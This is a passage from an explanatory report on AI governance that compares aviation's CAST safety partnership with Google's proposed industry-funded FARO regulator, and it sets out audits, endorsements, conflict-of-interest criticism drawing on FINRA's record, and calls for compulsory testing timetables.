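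Conner wanted Congress to write the missing rules. Under those rules, the president could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the decision, and the company could challenge it in court. That would bring the government's power over AI closer to the kind of authority that backs CAST.

### A regulator that the companies pay for

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies were looking to the financial industry for a model, rather than to CAST. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees US stockbrokers. The brokers fund it, and a federal agency supervises it. In June, Google proposed a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO.

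| | CAST | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Organisations that choose to join | Companies that have developed a frontier model |
| Government's role | Equal partner | Supervisor |
| Who decides | All members, by consensus | A board of independent directors and industry representatives |
| Main output | Agreed safety measures | Standards and tests |
| Checks | Members report their progress | Independent auditors report every year |
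| Publication | Little about individual companies | Audit reports stay confidential |

At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. The company would also have to attest to this before releasing a significantly new model. Once FARO had developed technical standards, it could require audits of the models themselves. Google's president of global affairs described the audits as voluntary when introducing the plan in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

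Audits would give FARO a check that CAST never had. However, Google wants to let companies respond to the findings with a plan for fixing problems before the auditors finish their report. This encourages quick repairs, but if the final report left out the original problem, other companies could not learn from it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could require them for any model distributed in the United States.

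The idea attracted unusually broad support. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Google argued that a body funded by industry could pay enough to hire experts and keep up with the technology. It could also give its staff security clearances to work with the government on classified threats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

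Critics doubted that companies would pay to be strictly supervised. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation was not viable and would create conflicts of interest. FINRA's record gives these doubts some support. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's warning label for high-risk brokers, in a year when FINRA gave the label to none. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepted a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies as long as they did not replace public oversight.

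On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two weeks later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the body's name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

FARO would be stronger than CAST because it could set standards and check whether companies meet them. But it would be judging the companies that fund it, a conflict of interest that CAST mostly avoids because the FAA decides whether CAST's members are safe enough to operate. FARO's federal supervisor would therefore need the expertise and the will to overrule it.

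Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a non-profit safety laboratory, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Aviation's experience supports him on the timetable. In 2003, CAST's team asked for a rule on classroom upset training, but airlines did not have to comply with one until 2019.
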